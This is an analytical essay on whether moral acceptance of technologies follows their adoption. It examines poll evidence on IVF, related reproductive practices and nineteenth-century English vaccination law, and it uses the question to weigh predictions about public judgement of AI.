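# How moral acceptance of new technologies has changed after adoption, and what that predicts for AI

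## What is moral acceptance of a technology, and how is it measured?

Moral acceptance of a technology is the judgement that using it is morally permissible. Many technologies that are now routine lacked it, or seemed to, when they were new. Newspapers and cartoonists mocked Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine with drawings of men with cows' heads. Clergymen and prominent scientists attacked in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a human egg outside the body. A popular account of technological history generalises from such cases that moral alarm comes first and approval follows once people use the technology. If that is right, current moral objections to artificial intelligence (AI) are a poor guide to how people will judge it in twenty years.

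Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine Reason, summed up this account in 2010, after the IVF pioneer Robert Edwards won the Nobel Prize. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee!* describes the usual reaction to much technological progress as "initial fear and loathing followed by a warm embrace". Bailey's main evidence is two American polls on IVF, a hostile one from 1969 and a friendly one from 1978, a month after the first IVF birth. He also cites contraception and artificial insemination. He predicts that most people will accept human cloning once a healthy clone is born, and the genetic enhancement of children once it is safe and effective. His 2004 column, Reason's *Should "Moral Vertigo" Make Biotech Fall Over?*, argues that people lose their fear as they come to understand the technology. A later post, Reason's *If People Could Genetically Modify Their Children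 to Be Smarter, Would They?*, lists four stages: revulsion, fascination, acceptance and finally mandates.

For this to hold, several things have to be true together. Most of the public must have objected at the start, and on moral grounds. Most must later judge the technology permissible, on a measure that allows comparison with the first one. The change must follow adoption, meaning the technology's passage into ordinary use, and must happen because of it. And the pattern must show up in technologies chosen without regard to how their stories ended, since a list of technologies that people now accept will show acceptance every time. (That last distortion is a selection effect.)

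Bailey offers little evidence of initial attitudes. For contraception, he cites the Comstock Act of 1873, a man's conviction in 1915 for handing over a birth control pamphlet, and a Jesuit's lecture in 1930. These show the views of legislators, judges and clergy. His only evidence of public opinion before the pill became commonplace is an informal survey of 200 Cornell freshmen in 1965, and most of them, churchgoers included, wanted the university clinic to prescribe it. His predictions are also hard to refute, because he can say that any technology people still reject is in the "yuck phase" or not yet safe enough.

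### Judgement, use, law and legitimacy

Specialists use "acceptance" to mean different things. In *Making sense of acceptance and acceptability*, Moesker, Pesch and Doorn (2024) reviewed widely cited research on energy technologies and found that innovation scholars often mean measurable use, social scientists mean a positive response or tolerance, and ethicists distinguish whether a community accepts something from whether it should. According to one of the works they review, people put up with all sorts of unwanted outcomes once a technology is in place. The term covers at least four things that need separate names.

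The first of these is moral judgement, which the polling company Gallup measures directly. Every year since 2001, it has asked Americans whether they consider each practice on a list morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether they think it should be legal (Good Faith Media, *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues*, 2026).

People can use a technology that they judge to be wrong. Genetically modified (GM) food had been in general use for about twenty years when *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott et al., 2016) reported that 64% of its American sample opposed the genetic engineering of plants and animals. Bailey's later post conflates use with moral judgement. It quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh on a Pew poll in which 83% of Americans said that altering a baby's genes for intelligence takes medical advances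 too far. Volokh guesses that the 83% "won't matter at all", because parents will want clever children. This forecast is about what people will do, and it could come true even if most of them still thought the practice wrong.

Moral acceptance also differs from support for regulation. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable, yet 43% favoured giving human embryos some legal rights, a step that had led clinics in Alabama to suspend treatment earlier that year. Because the two figures add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the public must have held both views. People can also think something is morally wrong without wanting to ban it. A Gallup summary reports that a slim majority call changing one's gender morally wrong while only about a third want laws against gender-affirming care for minors,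 though the two questions concern different groups of patients.

Legitimacy concerns who holds power over a technology more than the technology itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if people believe in its authority, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in legality. Applied to technology, descriptive legitimacy means that people accept a technology, and those who control it, as rightful. The definition includes those in control because, as Scheer and Sonnberger argue, people who accept or refuse a technology are fundamentally responding to the actors behind it. For example, gas extraction set off earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen, and research that Moesker and colleagues cite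 identified trust and honesty as critical in the dispute. A resident could think it permissible to heat a house with gas and still deny that the operator and the ministry had the right to decide how much to extract.

Normative legitimacy is whether a technology deserves moral acceptance, regardless of what people think of it. Taebi warns in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that policymakers who look only at social acceptance can miss ethical problems, especially when the risks cross borders or generations. For example, a town may welcome a nuclear waste storage site, but people born there in three hundred years will bear part of the risk and can't be surveyed now.

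### How to tell whether opinion has changed

Pollsters' basic tool is a question repeated in the same words in different years. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that the share of Americans who called birth control, Bailey's own example, morally acceptable fell from 92% in 2022 to 90% in 2024 and 83% in 2026, a record low. A large majority still accepts it, but a single poll would have missed the decline, which came more than sixty years after the pill went on sale. Gallup also finds that over two decades Americans have grown more accepting of most practices on its list, which includes divorce and sex outside marriage, with a plateau or retreat in recent years. When approval of a technology rises over the same period, part of the rise may reflect this wider trend rather than adoption.

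Small changes of wording can affect poll results more than real changes of opinion do. Bailey's 2004 column cites two polls on cloning research to produce stem cells. A lobby group for medical research found more than two-thirds of Americans in favour, while the Catholic bishops' conference found 24%. The first poll referred to fertilised eggs and listed the benefits, while the second referred to live human embryos and listed the arguments against. Comparing the two as if they measured a change over time would suggest a large rise or fall in support, depending on which was used as the earlier figure.

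An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes a "significant decrease" in opposition to IVF, from 28% who opposed it in 1978 as "not natural" to 12% who called it morally wrong in a 2013 Pew survey. These figures come from different questions. Pew also let people say that IVF was not a moral issue, and 46% did. So at most 42% can have picked "morally acceptable" in 2013, compared with 82% in Gallup's 2024 poll, where the reported choice was between acceptable and wrong. Most of that gap probably comes from the answer options rather than from a change in views, since the share calling IVF wrong hardly differed (12% in 2013 and 10% in 2024).

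Polls from before and after a technology's arrival are especially hard to compare. Before it arrives, people are judging a description, often one they are hearing for the first time, so the question has to explain the technology. Afterwards, they are judging something that someone they know may have used, and the technology itself may have changed. Pollsters also tend to ask about an issue while it is controversial and stop once the controversy ends. Gallup first included IVF in its list of moral issues in 2024, the year of the Alabama ruling. The General Social Survey, a long-running American academic survey, dropped its question about outlawing interracial marriage once almost nobody supported such a law. A vague question is also hard to interpret even when pollsters repeat it. In 1986, 77% of Americans approved of scientists "changing the makeup of human cells" to reduce the risk of fatal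 disease, and in 1996 84% did. The Houston Chronicle interpreted the increase as growing acceptance of genetically altered babies, which the question didn't mention.

Suppose that the wording is identical and the samples are good, and approval rises. It still does not follow that anybody has changed their mind. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, pointed out that public opinion can change because publics change. Older people die, younger ones come of age, and the average moves. This is cohort replacement. An invented town of 100 adults, surveyed twice at an interval of twenty-five years, shows how far it can go:

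| Generation | Approval within the generation | Approvers, first survey | Approvers, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest (40 people) | 30% | 12 | all have died |
| Middle (30 people) | 50% | 15 | 15 |
| Young (30 people) | 70% | 21 | 21 |
| Newcomers (40 people) | 80% | not yet adult | 32 |
| Whole town | | 48 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Approval has risen by twenty points, from a minority to a solid majority. Yet the 60 people who took part in both surveys gave the same answers each time, 36 of them in favour. In general, the change in average approval equals the change due to the mix of generations plus the change due to opinion shifting within them. Here opinion within generations did not shift, so the whole rise came from the change in their mix.

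Firebaugh applied this kind of decomposition to American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Turnover and individual change both contributed substantially. Turnover moved attitudes steadily in one direction, while the contribution of individual change fluctuated from survey to survey.

Stronger evidence comes from panels, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how people's answers change. In the active updating model, a person's current answer is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since (yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ), so changes persist. In the settled dispositions model, it is a fixed personal baseline plus a temporary disturbance (yₜ = U + vₜ), so people drift back to their baseline. Across 183 questions in American panels from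 2006 to 2014, the settled dispositions model generally fitted better. Most apparent changes of mind were short-lived or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on high-profile issues.

Kiley and Vaisey did not study people who had just encountered a new technology, so their result is only a default expectation. But it bears on Bailey's claim that revulsion over IVF "swiftly" turned to approval. Generational replacement is too slow to change opinion much in a month, or even in the two years it took approval of birth control to fall by seven points. Such fast change requires individuals to change their minds, which Kiley and Vaisey found to be rare.

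### Objections in principle and conditional objections

Whether people are likely to change their minds depends partly on what they object to. A conditional objection is to a risk, a cost or a way of using the technology, for example that a vaccine might be contaminated or that only the rich will get a treatment. It no longer applies if the problem is fixed. An objection in principle is to the practice itself, so better safety or greater benefit would not remove it. Bailey's proviso that enhancement must first become "safe and effective" answers conditional objections, but not the objection that parents have no right to design a child.

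Researchers have used surveys to try to distinguish moral opposition from opposition based on costs and benefits. Scott et al. asked 859 Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals, including whether it should be prohibited however great the benefits and however minor the risks. They classed opponents who agreed as "absolutists". After excluding people with contradictory answers, they found that 515 of the remaining 803 were opposed, and that 366 of those opponents (71%) were absolutists. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025) used nationally representative samples and found even higher shares of absolutists among opponents in the United States (81.3%), Germany (87.4%) and France (93.1%). Absolutists hold what psychologists call a moralised attitude, which is based on right and wrong and changes little in response to evidence about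 costs and benefits.

*No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) questions whether people can accurately report that they would oppose something however great its benefits. It argues that almost anyone would say this about child prostitution, yet they condemn it because it harms children, and they cannot picture the benefits. Gray and Schein also reanalysed the 2013 data that Scott et al. had used. Among the absolutists, who said they would prohibit GM food whatever its benefits, perceived risk strongly predicted support for restrictions on it (a coefficient of 0.56, against 0.08 for disgust). Perceived risk was a weaker predictor among the other opponents (0.41).

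This objection is serious but not decisive. The outcome in that analysis was support for regulation, which Gray and Schein treat as a moral judgement, though someone can hold one view without the other. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people who already think a food is wrong may come to believe it is dangerous. The later study by Inbar and colleagues found that self-described absolutists were less willing to eat GM food and more willing to campaign against it than other opponents were. Their answer therefore identifies a distinct group, but it does not show that they would still oppose GM food if they came to believe it harmless. Only a study that changed their beliefs about harm could test that.

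In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint reporting two studies, most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their view. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, measures principled opposition with three statements, such as that autonomous lethal weapons are morally unacceptable. None of the three rules out objections based on consequences, so someone who objects to such weapons only because they expect them to hit the wrong targets could agree with all three.

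### Dates and data for five technologies

The claim that alarm about a new technology turns into approval is easier to test if pollsters began asking about the technology before it was widely used. For vaccination, they began more than a century after it was in wide use. Such dates are approximate because there is no agreed threshold for what counts as wide use.

| Technology | First use | Wide use | Earliest usable opinion data |
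|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 1796 (Jenner) | 19th century; compulsory for infants in England and Wales from 1853 | None before modern polling began in the 1930s |
| Organ transplants | 1954 (first successful kidney transplant); 1967 (first human heart transplant) | 1980s, with better drugs against rejection | Late 1960s, largely on willingness to donate |
| IVF | 1978 (first birth) | Gradual from the 1980s; over a million American births since 1985 | 1969, nine years before the first birth |
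| GM crops | 1994 (first GM food on sale in the United States) | From the late 1990s, mainly in the Americas | Around 1990, on biotechnology in general |
| Internet | 1969 (research network); 1991 (public web) | About 2000, when half of American adults were online | Mid-1990s |

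## Did the public come round to IVF?

In IVF, a doctor collects eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilises them with sperm in a laboratory dish and transfers one or more of the resulting embryos to her uterus. Clinics usually fertilise more eggs than they can transfer at once, and they freeze, donate or discard the embryos left over.

Bailey says Americans recoiled from the idea of IVF in the 1960s but embraced it within weeks of the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978. IVF supports his account only if the public was alarmed at first.

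### Who objected before 1978

The physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe began trying to fertilise human eggs for implantation about ten years before Louise Brown's birth, and most of their early critics were specialists. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report to a committee of the House of Representatives, covered IVF along with genetics. It found that the loudest criticism came from biomedical scientists, ethicists and philosophers, and "not, as yet, in a concerted fashion from the general public". (Its cover letter does mention widespread public concern.)

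The sociologist Bernard Barber gave a similar account to the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the American government on whether to fund IVF research. In a statement included in the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), he said that concern had stayed within small, well-informed elites. Even the Hastings Center Report, a journal meant to bring bioethics to a wider public, had run no article on human IVF in its first eight years.

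For the same volume, the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve issues by how often they came up in the ethical literature. Harm to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and whether IVF was unnatural ninth.

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, asked in the title of a 1971 article whether IVF amounted to "unethical experiments on the unborn". This worry about harm was a conditional objection, which evidence of safety could remove. But nobody could get that evidence without using IVF to produce children, who could not consent to the trial before they existed.

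The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey published a two-part attack on IVF in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1972, and the journal ran an editorial against further work. Better safety data would not have satisfied him. *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), a summary of his testimony to the board by the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, gives his verdict as "not now, not ever". One of his reasons was that the country was already bitterly divided over abortion.

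On the embryo, Walters cites André Hellegers and Richard McCormick, who pointed out that Edwards and Steptoe had lost about 200 transferred embryos before they succeeded. Hellegers and McCormick argued that people who are unsure whether something is a human life should give it the benefit of the doubt. Edwards, who did not regard the early embryo as a human subject, argued that many people implicitly accept the loss of such embryos, since contraceptive coils almost certainly expel them. The theologian George Lobo noted that in ordinary reproduction about half of all embryos die in their first two weeks.

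The Catholic Church also objected that conception should result from intercourse between husband and wife, so a 1987 Vatican instruction rejected IVF even when a married couple used their own eggs and sperm and no embryo died. There were secular critics too. According to a University of Cambridge history of reproduction, Kass warned of a slippery slope towards growing babies entirely in the laboratory, and radical feminists feared that men would take control of reproduction.

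### What the polls of 1969 and 1978 measured

The evidence that the wider public shared this hostility comes from one Harris poll. Bailey reports in Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids* that in 1969 a majority of Americans believed producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but gives neither the poll's question nor the percentage.

The missing question matters because "test-tube baby" had no settled meaning before 1978. In the mid-1970s, the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science, asked in a questionnaire whether it was ethical to "develop human life outside of the uterine environment (test tube babies)". That could describe a few days in a dish or nine months in a tank, and someone who heard "test-tube baby" in 1969 may well have pictured the latter.

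In 1978, Gallup's interviewers told respondents that the doctor had fertilised the woman's egg with her husband's sperm and implanted the embryo, and that the baby "was born like other babies". They then explained that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. According to the report that the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted, 60% were in favour, 27% were opposed and 13% had no opinion. Kiefer (2003), looking back at the poll in *Gallup Brain*, puts opposition at 28%. In a separate question, 53% said they would be willing to undergo IVF themselves if they could not otherwise have a child.

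Gallup included a reason in each answer. The reason against IVF was about nature, so people who worried about birth defects or discarded embryos had no suitable answer. The reason in favour appealed to sympathy for a childless couple.

Harris also polled 1,501 American women that week, and their support for IVF depended heavily on the question. Asked about the procedure that had produced Louise Brown, 52% approved, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. But 85% thought it should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, so at least 33% supported access without saying they approved. And 63% wanted to prohibit IVF until further testing had settled its effect on birth defects.

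The polls of 1969 and 1978 may reflect a shift in opinion, but they can't establish one. Harris ran the first and Gallup the second, and Gallup's respondents heard a reassuring description of something that had just worked. Retellings tend to hide these differences. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, quotes researchers who write that "the same poll" found, a month after the birth, that over 60% supported IVF and would consider using it themselves. But Gallup's was a separate poll, its interviews took place within two weeks of the birth, and 53% of respondents were willing to use IVF.

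Even if opinion did swing between the two polls, adoption cannot have been the cause, because there was only one IVF baby in the world in early August 1978. The change between the polls was the birth of a healthy child, a trigger event that partly answered the most common objection in the specialist literature.

Much depended on that child's health. *A Baby Named Louise* describes more than sixty tests done on her in her first days. Before the embryo transfer, her parents had to agree to prenatal testing and to an abortion if it found an abnormality. Their contract with a newspaper group promised the full fee only if she was not "significantly malformed or mentally retarded". Brown later wrote that it was hard to tell what would have happened to IVF if she had been born with a disability.

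The British press treated the birth as a happy family story. *‘Now She’s Just an Ordinary Baby’* calls the coverage straightforwardly celebratory, and notes that a more hostile press could have used details such as the agreement about abortion. *Looking into the Test Tube* finds the same hopeful framing in a television documentary made with Steptoe and Edwards's help. It says public fears emerged in the 1980s, when Britain was debating research on embryos, whereas the usual story puts the alarm first.

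Members of the public who objected in 1978 also had different reasons from the specialists. When Harris asked disapproving women to explain in their own words, 47% gave answers that it coded as "unnatural" and 30% gave moral or religious reasons. If the objection that IVF was unnatural faded as IVF proved successful, it was probably unease at something strange for many people, even though it looks like an objection in principle.

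### Twenty years of the same question in Australia

Australia has much better data. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reports fourteen national surveys by the Morgan polling company, of about 1,000 people each, between July 1981 and November 2001. Every survey asked whether people approved of the "test-tube baby method" for helping married couples who can't have children, without offering reasons for or against. Co-author Carl Wood was an IVF doctor, but the pollsters did the interviewing.

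Approval was 77% in the first survey, fell by about eight points the next year and reached 86% in 2001. The first figure matters most for judging whether the public came round to IVF, because Australia had seen only a handful of IVF births by July 1981. Most of the public already approved before the technology was in ordinary use.

The rise in approval also came late. Approval averaged 74.8% across the surveys from July 1982 to January 1997, slightly below where it had started, and 85.6% in the surveys of 2000 and 2001. The earlier average may hide a gradual recovery from the low of 1982, and Kovacs and colleagues describe a steady rise. They suggest that the initial fall was related to bad publicity over issues such as discarding spare embryos. By 2001 nearly 2% of Australian babies were conceived through IVF, and they think this and constant media discussion may have helped raise approval.

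Approval may also have risen because younger generations replaced older ones. The Morgan figures do not isolate this effect, but support fell steeply with age in the American polls of 1978. In Gallup's, 71% of people under thirty favoured IVF, against 47% of those aged fifty or over. Nearly all of the older group had died by 2024, when Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable. If every later generation had matched the under-thirties of 1978 and nobody had changed their mind, approval would still have risen from 60% to about 71%, half of the rise to 82%. This is only a rough guide, since the two polls asked different questions.

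Understanding may matter too, as Bailey argues, but the 1978 poll is weak evidence for this. In the poll, 75% of people who could correctly explain how IVF worked were in favour of it, compared with 53% of those who couldn't. But college-educated people were three times as likely as those with only a grade-school education to explain it correctly, and they may have been more favourable for other reasons.

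### Acceptance came one practice at a time

"IVF" in most of these polls means a married couple using their own eggs and sperm. Other uses of the same techniques had much less support. In the Harris poll of 1978, where 85% of women would have made IVF available to infertile married couples, 22% would have made it available to infertile single women and 11% to lesbians or homosexuals. The Morgan surveys allow some comparisons over time:

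| Practice | Approval in earlier survey | Approval in later survey |
|---|---|---|
| IVF for infertile married couples | 77% (1981) | 86% (2001) |
| Donating spare embryos to other couples | 45% (1982) | 65% (1993) |
| Surrogacy, with no mention of payment | 32% (1982) | no repeat of this wording |
| Altruistic surrogacy | no earlier question | 53% (1993) |
| Commercial surrogacy | no earlier question | 30% (1993) |
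| Donor sperm for single women | 18% (1993) | 38% (2000) |
| Donor sperm for lesbian women | 7% (1993) | 31% (2000) |

The rise in approval of embryo donation came, on balance, from people who had been undecided rather than from opponents. The undecided share fell from 25% to 5%, while disapproval was 30% in both years.

On surrogacy, where a woman carries a child for someone else, Kovacs and colleagues conclude that approval of the altruistic kind rose significantly and approval of the commercial kind did not change. But they compare both with the 1982 question, which did not mention payment, so neither comparison uses the same question twice. The 1993 survey is more useful on its own. In it, approval was 23 points lower for commercial surrogacy than for altruistic surrogacy, although the medical procedure is identical. Many Americans' approval also depended on the circumstances. In a 1987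 poll for Parents magazine, 15% approved of surrogacy in any circumstances, 43% in certain circumstances and 32% in none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds*.

Approval of donor sperm for lesbian women rose more than fourfold in seven years, yet 59% still disapproved in 2000. Sperm donation was an old technique by then, so respondents were judging who should have children. The change probably came more from shifting views of homosexuality and single motherhood than from experience of fertility clinics.

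### Three countries, three kinds of law

If law simply followed opinion, countries with broadly favourable publics would have regulated IVF in similar ways. They did not.

Britain built a detailed licensing system. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, and its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license clinics and laboratories. It also recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation. At about that point the embryo can no longer split into twins, and it develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. The rule was a compromise that inspectors could check by counting days. Three members of the committee dissented because they opposed all embryo research.

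For a time Parliament seemed to agree with the dissenters. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but its opponents stopped it by using up the time available for it. Five years later the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to permit the research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 put the licensing authority and the fourteen-day rule into law.

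The United States restricted federal funding for IVF research but left clinics largely alone. Federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF research before the government could pay for it. The health department received an application in 1977, and the Ethics Advisory Board agreed to review it in May 1978. That September, after Louise Brown's birth, the health secretary asked the board to consider human IVF in general. In 1979 the board judged such research acceptable within limits, including a fourteen-day limit like the one Warnock later proposed. But the department funded nothing and let the board lapse in 1980, so no application could get the required review. Congress abolished the requirement in 1993, but since 1996 a clause in the annual spending bill has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. Private clinics grew without a federal licensing system,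 and the main federal statute about them, passed in 1992, covers how they report success rates.

Americans had never supported federal funding as much as they supported IVF itself. Gallup's 1978 report opened with the claim that most Americans would approve of federal funding, but none of the questions it reported mentioned funding. Harris did ask about funding, and women opposed it by 50% to 42%.

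Germany's Embryo Protection Act, passed in 1990, the same year as Britain's Act, makes it a crime to transfer donated eggs, to fertilise more eggs than the doctor intends to transfer in one cycle, or to use embryos for research. The memory of Nazi eugenics influenced the debate. More recently, *Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology*, a survey of more than 6,000 people in six European countries, found favourable views overall and listed German respondents among the groups with positive attitudes.

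### The embryo returns to court

The objection about the embryo lasted longer than the others. In 1979 Walters expected technical progress to resolve much of it, since clinics could fertilise one egg at a time and freeze the other eggs. Clinics mostly froze embryos instead, and built up large stores that might never be used.

In Alabama, several couples sued after a hospital patient got into a store of frozen embryos and dropped theirs. The state's Supreme Court ruled on 16 February 2024 (the date given by Baptist News Global) that frozen embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped treatment, fearing liability if embryos were destroyed. Within weeks the legislature of one of the country's most conservative states had passed a law shielding IVF providers from prosecution, and clinics reopened. The law did not say that an embryo is not a child.

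Many Americans also seem to accept IVF but not the destruction of embryos. In May 2024 Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable, while 49% said the same of destroying frozen embryos created by IVF and 43% disagreed. At least 33% therefore accepted the treatment without accepting one of its routine consequences. Among weekly churchgoers, the most doubtful group, 63% accepted IVF, but a majority thought it wrong to destroy the embryos.

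Fewer people want to turn that view into law. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Most support protecting access to IVF* summarises another 2024 poll, in which a quarter of adults wanted to make destroying IVF embryos illegal, about a third opposed such a law, and four in ten were neither for nor against it. About six in ten adults favoured protecting access to IVF, including 56% of Republicans.

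Organised religious opposition to IVF grew in the same year, more than forty years after the technology first worked. In June 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution on reproductive technology. It called on members to affirm the value of every embryo and to use only technologies consistent with this, especially in the number of embryos created. The resolution condemned the way most clinics practise IVF but did not ask for a ban.

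### Choosing between embryos

The newest dispute is over which embryo to transfer. In polygenic screening, a laboratory reads many genetic variants, most with tiny effects, in each embryo and combines them into a score for disease risk or a trait such as height. American companies sell these scores to IVF patients, and some also predict intelligence.

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of the field, describes a representative American survey in which 72% approved of the practice. Depending on the condition, 72% to 77% approved of selecting for health, but only 30% to 36% approved of selecting for traits. In another survey, of 6,823 people, 48% had no moral objection to selecting embryos for educational attainment, and 38% said they were more likely than not to do it. The review warns that such answers may be first reactions to a general idea.

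Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, tested how firm the approval is. Participants who saw a list of concerns at the start of the survey were less likely to approve and more likely to be uncertain than those who saw it at the end, but only slightly more of them disapproved. Opinion here seems easy to change, and could move in either direction.

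The researchers BioEdge quotes want policymakers to take polygenic screening seriously while it is still rare, and they cite the sharp turn in opinion on IVF to show how fast a practice can become normal. Their advice may well be right, but IVF is a poor precedent because the first reliable polls already showed that a majority approved of it, while selection for traits starts with approval from about a third of the public.

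Choosing a child's sex is a closer comparison, because it too uses IVF for something other than infertility or disease. The Progress Educational Trust's *US survey reveals support for reproductive genetic testing* describes an earlier American survey in which 67% approved of testing embryos for fatal diseases, but most opposed testing to choose sex. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* found that when Australians were asked the same question in 2007 and 2016, about two-thirds disapproved of using IVF to choose a child's sex both times, and the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. These figures show that familiarity with IVF did not lead people to accept every use of it. However, national guidelines kept Australian clinics from offering sex selection without a medical reason, so the figures can't show what would have happened if people had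 seen it in use.

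## Why has acceptance of vaccination risen and fallen?

Unlike IVF, vaccination has been required by laws that fined parents who refused it for their children or barred those children from school. Someone can think vaccination is good and still object to such laws, and opinion on the two has often moved separately. Modern pollsters can ask about each, but the evidence for the nineteenth century is cruder, consisting of how many people refused, what their spokesmen said and how Parliament responded.

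### Jenner's critics

Before Jenner, doctors protected people against smallpox by variolation, which meant deliberately infecting them with matter from a smallpox patient. In the Boston epidemic of 1721, variolation killed 2% of those who received it, while smallpox killed 14.9% of those who caught it naturally, as Nuwarda, Ramzan and colleagues report in *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2022). Jenner's vaccine of 1796 used cowpox, a much milder disease.

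Local clergymen argued that mixing animal matter with human flesh violated God's will. They objected in principle, so no improvement in the vaccine could have answered them. The fear behind the cow-headed cartoons, that vaccination would give people the features of cows, was hard to sustain once thousands had been vaccinated without this happening.

Some safety worries had a better basis. *The Government and Vaccination*, an 1899 editorial in the medical journal The Hospital, admitted that vaccination had in rare cases caused erysipelas, a skin infection, or introduced other contaminants. The editorial called the risk infinitesimal and said better methods and cleanliness had dealt with it.

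The disgust at animal matter lasted longer. In 1913, after more than a century of vaccination, an anonymous columnist in the same journal complained in *The British Attitude Towards Vaccination Laws* that campaigners still told the public it was disgusting to put matter from diseased animals into human bodies. Long use had not ended the objection, though we can't tell from one hostile columnist how many people shared it.

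### England makes vaccination compulsory

In England, an 1840 Act offered vaccination free and banned variolation. In 1853 Parliament made vaccination compulsory for infants in their first three months, and riots broke out in several towns. The 1867 Act extended the duty to children up to fourteen and tightened the penalties, so that the authorities could prosecute the same parents repeatedly. Opponents founded the Anti-Compulsory Vaccination League in London that year. According to Nuwarda and colleagues, they argued for personal freedom and choice.

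Compulsion had created a new kind of objection, which repealing the penalties would have removed without any change to the vaccine. The League also drew in people who thought vaccination useless or dangerous, so we can't tell from its size how many objected only to the law.

Leicester became the centre of resistance. Tens of thousands of people marched there in March 1885, and the town largely stopped enforcing the Acts. It relied instead on finding smallpox cases quickly, isolating the patients and keeping the people around them at home.

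The doctor James Grey Glover attacked this policy in The Times in 1894. In *Small-Pox and Vaccination at Leicester*, he called the town lawless and blamed its leaders for the deaths of fourteen unvaccinated children. But he had also visited Leicester for the Lancet and learned that the medical officer, the sanitary inspectors, the nurses and the other people in a patient's house had all been revaccinated. He challenged the town to send unvaccinated staff to the next case, meaning to expose hypocrisy. If his facts were right, Leicester's officials had rejected compulsory vaccination for infants but still relied on the vaccine.

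Glover also described how, when smallpox broke out in the Marylebone area of London after years of near absence, people rushed to the vaccination stations they had neglected. Something similar may have happened in Stockholm, where vaccination had fallen to about 40% by 1872, against about 90% in the rest of Sweden, and rose again after a major epidemic in 1874. Many of those who came forward had presumably skipped vaccination because smallpox seemed remote, since people who thought vaccination wrong would have been less likely to change their minds so quickly.

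### What the conscience clause changed

In 1898, on the recommendation of a Royal Commission, Parliament passed an Act that let parents opt out of vaccinating their children. Parents who did not believe that vaccination was safe or effective could satisfy a magistrate of their objection and get a certificate that protected them from penalties. The Act gave doctors no similar right to refuse. Fiala, Arthur and Martzke (2025) trace the first medical use of the term "conscientious objector" to the Act in *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care*.

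Critics immediately blamed the clause for low vaccination. Newspapers reported that a Conservative member of Parliament planned a bill to repeal it, and in February 1899 Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible, answered with figures that *The Government and Vaccination* reprinted. The number of children left unvaccinated each year had risen steadily from 136,000 in 1885 to 370,000 in 1898. With about 890,000 births in an average year, that is an increase from roughly 15% to 40%. (The counts may include babies who died before they were due for vaccination, which would make both percentages too high.)

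Over the whole period, 3,235,000 children went unvaccinated, and magistrates had issued 239,000 certificates by 1 January 1899. The editorial concluded that the Act had legalised about one-seventh of the neglect of vaccination, but its own figures give about one-fourteenth.

Chaplin was right that the decline came before the clause. Most of it happened while the law still punished refusal, so the clause cannot have caused it. His ratio is less convincing as a measure of the clause's effect, because it compares a few months of certificates with fourteen years of neglect. Chaplin said it was too early to judge, but he reported one hopeful sign, that demand for the government's vaccine had grown so much that his department needed more staff to make it.

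*The Surreptitious Abolition of Compulsory Vaccination* (1907), another article in The Hospital, is better evidence because it opposed exemptions. It called the exemption clause indefensible in principle but conceded that the clause had "not militated against the practice of vaccination" and that exempting objectors had worked rather better than punishing them. So the older decline explains most of the refusals, and the clause mainly made them legal.

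The article opposed a bill to make exemption easier. From 1907 a parent no longer had to convince a magistrate, and could instead make a formal declaration before a commissioner for oaths for between 1s. and 1s. 6d. Vaccination meant visits to or from a doctor and a baby who was briefly ill. The journal argued that a law is not compulsory if obeying it is more trouble than avoiding it. It also quoted a member of Parliament who was certain that smallpox would return. Smallpox did spread widely in England in the 1920s, mostly in a mild form that killed few people.

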